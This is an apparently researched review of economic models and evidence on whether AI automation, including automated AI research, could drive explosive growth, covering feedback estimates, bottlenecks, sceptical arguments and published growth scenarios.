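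This condition is right, but its published proof was wrong. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) reports that Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected there was a simpler proof and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a short proof that Jones calls elegant and wishes he had thought of in 2017.

The short proof replaces capital and technology with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ), which removes each variable's diminishing returns from its own equation. Leaving out depreciation and constants:

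dk/dt = aⁿ, with n = σ/(1 − φ)

da/dt = kᵐ, with m = β/(1 − α)

γ is the product of n and m. Combining the equations shows that a eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times a^η, where η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1). η is above 1 exactly when γ is, and this produces a singularity. In the example with σ at 1, η is 1.5. Depreciation cannot prevent the singularity, because it rises only in proportion to k, and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

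### Research sectors that help one another

Treating all research as one activity hides large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, in which progress in one can make research in the others more productive. In this technological loop, better chips, for example, let AI companies run more automated researchers, which can improve both software and the next generation of chips. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computers and research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

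A simplified model shows how the loops add up. In this model, the supply of AI labour depends on spending on chips, chip quality and software efficiency. The model assumes that spending on chips stays a constant share of output, the human workforce is constant, capital's share is one third, and a Cobb–Douglas function combines AI and human work. It sets returns to research at 5 for chips, 1 for software and one third for other technology.

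The table shows how much additional AI labour each 1 percent increase in AI labour eventually produces. Growth explodes if the total is above 1 percent.

| Route | AI does 10% of human tasks in every sector | AI does all software research and 5% of human tasks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| More efficient software | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| AI labour raises output, which pays for chips | 0.10% | 0.05% |
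| Better technology elsewhere raises output, which pays for chips | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| Total | 0.75% | 1.3% |

In the first case, the total would reach 1 percent if AI did about 13 percent of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues' own calibration gives the same threshold when AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. They also report, in a column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the long-run growth rate.

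The threshold is this low mainly because of chip research. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In a simplified version of their model, the ratio is five, and lowering the return to chip research from 5 to 1 would raise the threshold from 13 to 29 percent. The high return reflects decades in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and it may not last. The model also leaves out the years companies need to build a chip factory.

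The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research paper gives the other well-known result but not the 13 percent threshold. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In the simplified version of the model, the small amount of automation in other sectors means that software research needs a return of only about 0.7, rather than 1, for growth to explode.

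A singularity can come that soon only because AI is already improving fast. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. By the singularity formula, a feedback strength of 0.1 produces a singularity in 500 years if growth starts at 2 percent a year, but in less than seven years if it starts at 150 percent. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy barely above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

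Both headline numbers depend on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, under which slow progress on the remaining human tasks never limits output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and describe their results as showing what is possible.

### How strong is the feedback in software?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the return to software research by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07.

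| Evidence | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's pooled measure | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The largest disagreement is over how fast efficiency improves. One of the four measures that Tadepalli pools shows the computing power needed to answer graduate-level science questions falling by a factor of 3.2 each year. Another, which counts only the improvements that help equally at any scale, shows a gain of 9 percent a year. Used alone, the first would give a return of 1.4 and the second 0.1.

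The low figure deserves some weight because, in the study behind it, most of the efficiency gains came from methods that help more as computing power increases. If that is typical, past software progress relied partly on growing computing power, and progress would slow if software had to improve itself on a fixed number of computers.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress: AI can become cheaper to use for tasks it already does, and it can learn to do more of the tasks that research requires. In this model, growth explodes only if both happen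 fast enough.

If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main assumption, an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, unlimited free AI labour would raise research output about 6-fold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent. If AI only gets more capable, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

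Tadepalli estimates progress in AI capability from the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

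That figure is based on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. Some work may be hard to automate for other reasons, such as a lack of clear feedback on whether it succeeded, and AI capability would then improve more slowly than the calculation implies.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only capability did. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges for the inputs only span the published evidence. The calculation is more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

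### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. An automated researcher can think of a thousand ways to train a model, but may need a thousand training runs to find out which one works. Tadepalli cites estimates of how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments, which range from not at all to quite easily.

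Even a middle case would weaken the feedback a good deal. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to progress, in a Cobb–Douglas function, and computing power for experiments has grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Tadepalli's efficiency figure then implies a return of about 0.9 to researchers and experiments together. If the number of chips stopped growing, the return to adding AI researchers would be only half that, about 0.45. A software explosion on a fixed number of computers would then be impossible, although feedback loops involving better and more numerous chips could still add to growth.

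Better researchers might need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every trial, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the AI's attempts with the best human attempt at each problem.

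The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost 282 dollars on average, compared with 9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If this carried over to research at the largest companies, it would ease the shortage of computing power faster than new chips do.

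The result may not carry over to real research, which often lacks the quick, reliable scores these problems had. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing time they used, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

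Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts' solutions contained none either, so the test is weak evidence on whether AI is less inventive than people. The results do suggest that the recent gains came from combining and adapting known methods, and those gains could slow if further progress requires new ideas.

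### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies already use AI for a large amount of their research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents did less total work than people in its research organisation until June, but by mid-August did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* calculates that growth rate from the value of this use at the prices outside customers pay.

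More hours of work don't necessarily produce proportionally more progress. OpenAI notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

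A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. Without help, agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed in 75 percent of those that required complex code for running finished models.

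These results do not mean that AI has passed the 13 percent threshold. The 46 percent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, while the threshold is a share of the work in every sector, including chip design and the production of ordinary goods. Even if AI did 46 percent of all software research, it would add only 0.46 to a feedback that has to exceed 1 in the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' model. To make up the difference, AI would have to do about 8 percent of human tasks in the rest of the economy.

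## What could hold growth down even if AI is very capable?

Very capable AI could leave growth in single digits if productivity in some essential work kept rising slowly. Economists call such work a bottleneck or a weak link. Most people on both sides of the debate accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how fast AI could remove them and whether people would keep spending much of their income on things only other people can provide.

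### Two tasks, one of them slow

Suppose an economy needs two tasks, computing (C) and nursing (N). Each starts with an output of 100 and receives half of all spending. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, total output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/N)

Computing then improves while nursing stays at 100. The last column gives the growth rate at each stage if computing grows 20 percent a year and nursing 1 percent.

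| Computing output | Total output | Share of spending on computing | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0% | 1.0% |

Unlimited computing only doubles output, because the same number of nurses still look after the patients. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between computing and nursing, output rises by at most 35%. If the economy needed the two in fixed proportions, better computing would add nothing.

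The economist William Baumol described this shift in spending in the 1960s, using the performing arts as an example. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. When people can't easily do without a slow-improving service, it takes a growing share of their spending, and the economy's growth rate falls towards that of the service.

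Computers fit this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen even faster than its use has grown.

The ceiling of 200 assumes that nobody changes jobs. If half the workforce did the computing and all of them retrained as nurses, nursing output would double and the ceiling would rise to 400. The limit therefore depends partly on how easily people can move into work that machines can't do.

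### What automation has done for growth so far

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, use this idea to explain American growth since 1950. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Their results are preliminary, and the figures here come from the March 2026 version of their paper.

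At the moment a firm switches, the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti express this as:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

Both growth rates in the brackets are for performing a given task. The baseline covers everything unrelated to machines, including people getting better at their tasks.

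To estimate the baseline, they needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each one had been automated at different dates. Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

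Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent should have made labour about 2.4 percent more productive each year. Measured growth was 2.3 percent, so labour productivity growth apart from automation was −0.1 percent. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

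The table gives the results by industry. The last column shows how much TFP growth each industry would have lost if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no more tasks after the first year.

| Industry | Period | Remaining tasks automated per year | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
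| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are minimum estimates if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti think this is likely because work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

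The 87 percent is so high because of the Baumol effect. If machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

The weakest part of this accounting is the estimate of how fast firms automated. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve at given tasks in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the growth is counted in the baseline instead. The gap was at least 5 points in every industry in the January version of the paper, and is at least 3 in the current version. Even without these data, it is plausible that machines improve faster than people at given tasks, but how much faster is still very uncertain.

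### What unlimited AI would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if some tasks suddenly became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and by about 2 percent if it is 0.5.

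They put all cognitive work at one third of GDP. For that share, the gain is less than 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, 50 percent if it is 0.5, and almost 240 percent if it is 0.75. Most of the estimates they cite for substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks should be even lower.

But the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. Once investment restored the old ratio of capital to output, the economy would be about 2.7 times its original size. Spread over 15 years, that would add almost 7 percentage points a year to growth. Few software engineers could quickly become equally productive electricians, so the true gain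 would probably be lower, but the small number from the formula is far from a firm limit.

### The simulated future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their projections. Higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set φ at −2, the value implied by economy-wide evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

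If automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference over the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

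In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet.

These numbers may change again. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post by Bayesian Investor, describes a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because of earlier automation.

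Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

feedback ≈ [growth of human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of output

With human productivity growing 0.5 percent a year and output 3 percent, the feedback is 0.95 at the historical automation rate and 2.06 at the rate in computers. Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1. Below that, with population growing 1 percent a year, growth eventually settles at 19 percent if the feedback is 0.95 and at 9 percent if it is 0.9. The automation rate is too uncertain for the model to establish whether the economy's feedback is above or below 1. The model's more robust result is that bottlenecks make the acceleration slow.

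### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold, from the previous section, depends on the assumption that slow tasks never limit output. When they include bottlenecks, growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations imply, by the approximation above, that growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, barely more than the historical average. For growth to become very fast soon, that rate has to be much higher. The table starts from the American record since 1950 and assumes that investment provides enough machines for the newly automated tasks.

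| Growth in output per worker | Remaining tasks automated per year, elasticity 0.3 | Remaining tasks automated per year, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (historical) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 30% | 21% | 13% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, automation would have to be about four times as fast as in the past for growth to reach 10 percent, and about twelve times as fast for it to reach 30 percent. For comparison, the computer industry managed 4.2 percent. If 81 percent of tasks are automated today, automating 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year would raise that share to about 93 percent in 15 years.

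The elasticity matters a good deal. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which has an elasticity of about 0.6, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth of 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

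In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In software research, AI agents that choose their own experiments are already taking over some of these decisions. Most other industries have no equivalent yet, and the growth rates in the table are for the whole economy.

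### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows growth above 10 percent. They still consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and Moll has a bet on the question. Their rough baseline is 4 to 5 percent. They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

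- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

They suggest thinking about how rich the population will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent a year, it is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This is a useful check against careless forecasts, but like the projection from 1750 described earlier, it could easily miss a break in the trend.

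Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Factories gained little from electric motors until they were rebuilt around them.

AI can spread faster because it reaches firms through computers and networks they already have. It is also improving in many occupations at once. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 40 language models attempted text-based work drawn from a list of over 11,000 tasks, and people with relevant experience rated the results. The researchers found broad, gradual improvement. That is some evidence against the idea that AI will transform only a few industries, but the research doesn't cover physical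 work, and gradual improvement would produce less of the sudden surge that double-digit growth requires.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that growth could be explosive for a short time if AI took over many tasks in less than ten years, even if people still did the rest. Moll and Imas's first condition is therefore mostly about how fast automation happens, and the historical record supports them on that point.

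Many jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate. Reading scans, for example, is only one part of a radiologist's job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training as a radiologist, because computers would soon read scans better than people. According to an interview in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Hinton was right about the scans, but American radiologists' pay and the number in training are now at record highs.

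O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future* describes work by Garicano, Li and Wu, who call such jobs "strongly bundled". AI first replaces people in weakly bundled jobs, where a firm can easily give some tasks to a machine and the rest to a person. Even there, firms keep employing people as long as lower prices attract enough new customers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* also suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs.

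Radiology shows how a job can survive partial automation, and is a counterexample to predictions about a job based on only one of its tasks. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do every part of a radiologist's work, including talking to patients and other doctors.

People may also want a person to provide some services, however good the machines are. Imas calls these services the relational sector, which *Will I still have a job* describes as the part of the economy where customers pay partly for human involvement. Live theatre and much of childcare probably belong to it.

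Human services could hold down total growth even if the rest of the economy grows quickly. Suppose people initially spend 20 percent of their income on human services whose output never grows, while the output of everything else grows 30 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, total growth starts at about 24 percent. After about eight years, human services take up two thirds of spending, growth has fallen to 10 percent, and the economy is 3.3 times its original size. It can never exceed five times its original size, but average growth over the first 15 years is still almost 11 percent.

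If human services started at 40 percent of spending, average growth over the 15 years would be only about 6 percent. A preference for human services could therefore rule out lasting explosive growth, but whether it rules out double-digit growth for a decade or so depends on the sector's initial size. Nobody can measure that size well today, because most people have never had the choice between a human teacher and an equally good machine.

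**Buyers and investment.** If AI replaces many workers, they may have less to spend, and firms won't build factories to make goods they can't sell. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, labour's share of income falls by a quarter, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job.

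But selling output also creates income, for the owners of machines if not for workers. If the economy grew 15 percent a year, total labour income would recover from such a fall in labour's share in about two years. Owners of capital also tend to save more, and their savings can pay for more machines. The danger is greater during the transition, when displaced workers cut their spending before firms and investors have raised theirs. A recession could delay fast growth for several years, which matters for a claim about the next 10 to 15 years.

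Cyber incidents could hold growth down because weak links make an economy vulnerable as well as slow. In the example with computing and nursing, making computing ten times as productive raises output from 100 to 182, but cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers output to 18. Jones warns that a criminal could use AI that excels at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

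A single attack would probably have to be enormous to keep average growth below 10 percent. If growth was otherwise 15 percent a year, permanently losing a tenth of output would set the economy back by about nine months. Repeated attacks, or rules that limited AI in response, could do more harm, although AI would also help firms defend themselves. Attacks seem a better reason to expect occasional bad years than to expect growth of 4 to 5 percent.

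**Automated research.** The previous section's estimates put the feedback in software research close to the level needed for an explosion, so explosive technological progress is far from assured. Research also has its own weak links, such as waiting for experimental results.

Double-digit growth may not require this condition, though. The calculation of AI workers' costs in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, described earlier, gives growth above 30 percent with no improvement in technology. Moll and Imas themselves say the basic logic of a growth explosion is that machines replace labour, which removes diminishing returns to capital. Automated research would make double-digit growth more likely and help it last, but an economy could grow that fast for a decade without a research explosion.

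Listing several conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be 17 percent. But they aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate most jobs quickly would probably also be good at research. A condition can also be partly met, which might lower growth from 20 percent to 12 percent rather than to 4 percent. Moll and Imas make a good case that fast growth needs more than capable AI, and their strongest points are about the speed of automation and what people will spend money on.

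### Regulation, land and energy

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth. They conclude that none is decisive, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Regulation could hold growth down, because governments could restrict how companies train or use AI. But to prevent explosive growth, the restrictions would probably have to be worldwide and last a long time, even as AI kept getting cheaper and more profitable. Suppose countries that produce 5 percent of world output allowed full automation and grew 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grew 3 percent. In less than 13 years, their economies would be as large as all the others combined. That would put great pressure on the other governments to allow it too. Regulation could much more easily delay fast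 growth by a decade, which would be enough to make Moll and Imas right.

Land and energy are harder to judge. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise these limits rarely calculate how much growth they would allow. Their own model gives one answer. If AI can do all human work, and research becomes harder at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth keeps accelerating as long as:

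β + 0.32 > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that people can build, including AI workers, rise by 1 percent. If land and other fixed resources account for 5 percent of production, β is 0.95 and the condition is easily met. Their share could be as high as 32 percent before the acceleration stopped.

This result depends on a Cobb–Douglas function, in which machines can always make up for scarce land. If the elasticity were below 1, fixed resources would eventually cap output, as nursing did. Energy is less fixed than land because people can build more power stations, but building them takes time and materials.

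The speed of physical change may be the greater problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even a century of growth at 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy about 30 times as large. There aren't enough of the resources people use today to produce that much with current methods, so production would have to change profoundly. At 30 percent growth a year, those changes would have to happen in 13 years.

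Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether slow construction would undermine their result and found that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them available lowered growth only slightly. Their test covers the time it takes to build a data centre, but not a shortage of sites, permits or copper that gets worse as construction speeds up.

They also doubt that people's preference for human work would stop explosive growth, arguing that people who raise this objection may underestimate the effects of AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. Based on the calculation for human services above, they seem right that this preference wouldn't prevent a spell of fast growth, but it could matter more for how long the spell lasts.

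Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are a rough estimate. They advise against high confidence because predicting explosive growth means applying models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. A sceptic in the Asterisk debate likewise argues that a simplification that is harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal when growth is ten times faster.

### Growth that GDP would miss

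GDP could also grow slowly while people gained a lot from AI, and the slow growth figure would be partly correct. In the example with computing and nursing, a hundredfold increase in computing makes output about 50 times larger if statisticians value everything at the original prices, but only about twice as large if they keep updating the prices. The second figure better measures what people gain, because extra computing becomes less useful as it grows while nursing stays the same.

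Other gains don't appear in GDP at all. Suppose a family used to pay a lawyer 1,000 dollars a year and now gets equally good advice from an AI subscription for 20 dollars a year. If statisticians recognised the two as the same service, they would record a 98 percent fall in its price and no change in the amount of advice. If they treated the subscription as a new product, real GDP would fall by about 980 dollars until the lawyer found other work, even though the family was still getting equally good advice.

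Free products are a larger gap in GDP. When people use a free AI system to plan a holiday or learn a language, GDP counts at most what the company spends or earns in providing it, such as advertising revenue. GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If AI helps doctors cure more patients in the same number of appointments, statisticians who measure output by counting appointments will record no growth.

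Moll and Imas mention such problems as another reason GDP might understate AI's benefits. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth partly avoids them, because it assumes that statistical agencies include new products and measure output at least as well as the richest countries do today. If agencies didn't meet that standard, official figures could show much slower growth even when actual growth met the definition.

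## What do models built for transformative AI project, and what does the economy show so far?

Growth theory describes the conditions for fast growth but doesn't predict when it would happen. A few teams have combined its equations with data on AI to project growth in specific years, and their results for the late 2020s range from slightly above trend to more than 20 percent a year. The economic data look ordinary so far, but they would also look ordinary in 2026 in a scenario where growth reaches 15 percent by 2030.

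### Three scenarios from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Chad Jones and three co-authors. Readers can enter their own assumptions in the online version, *What will our economic future look like?* Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to be important, and some of the paper's data come from how people use Claude. But the paper gives all its equations, and its modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's low estimate.

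Korinek and colleagues divide the American economy into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. The productivity gain is approximately:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

In the substantial scenario, the calculation gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The gain per task is in logarithms, so 0.45 means AI raises productivity on a task by 57 percent. The calculation is much like the one behind official projections, but it lets the inputs grow quickly. All three scenarios start from the same values for how much work AI affects and how often people use it.

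| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
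| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow 2 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, equal to almost half of today's cognitive work. Unemployment rises because a software engineer who loses a job can't quickly become an electrician. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in other occupations about a third higher.

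In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32 percent but TFP by only 13 percent. When AI replaces a worker, capital takes over the task, so the economy needs more capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

That much capital would be very hard to build in time. In the model, capital starts at about 3.5 times annual output, and in the extreme scenario it grows by more than 60 percent in three and a half years. This requires net investment of more than half of GDP each year, compared with about 7 percent in an economy growing 2 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that firms can finance computing in a world market and build it in a year or two. When they make capital much less responsive, the GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent, but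 even that would take net investment of over a third of GDP. The 15 percent growth rate therefore looks too high for the scenario's own assumptions about AI, unless a great deal of capital comes from abroad or computing gets much cheaper.

The model also leaves out things that could make growth faster. It has no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Its researchers make people more productive but don't improve AI itself, so the model lacks the research feedback behind a singularity. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound.

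### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy by the research organisation Epoch AI. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Using more compute to train AI lets it do more kinds of tasks, and using more to run AI supplies more digital workers. Both raise output, and the economy invests part of the gain in more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

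In GATE, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI is able to do 30 percent of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI actually does 30 percent of the work and growth is 15 percent. Growth is higher in GATE partly because the model includes no delay while firms learn to use AI.

Timing is the model's weakest point. Under its default settings, world growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI's own staff consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invests 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output and 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project.

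Epoch AI tested several changes that could slow growth:

- Making tasks harder to substitute for one another strengthens bottlenecks and delays the acceleration, but usually doesn't prevent it.
- If AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, initial investment barely changes.
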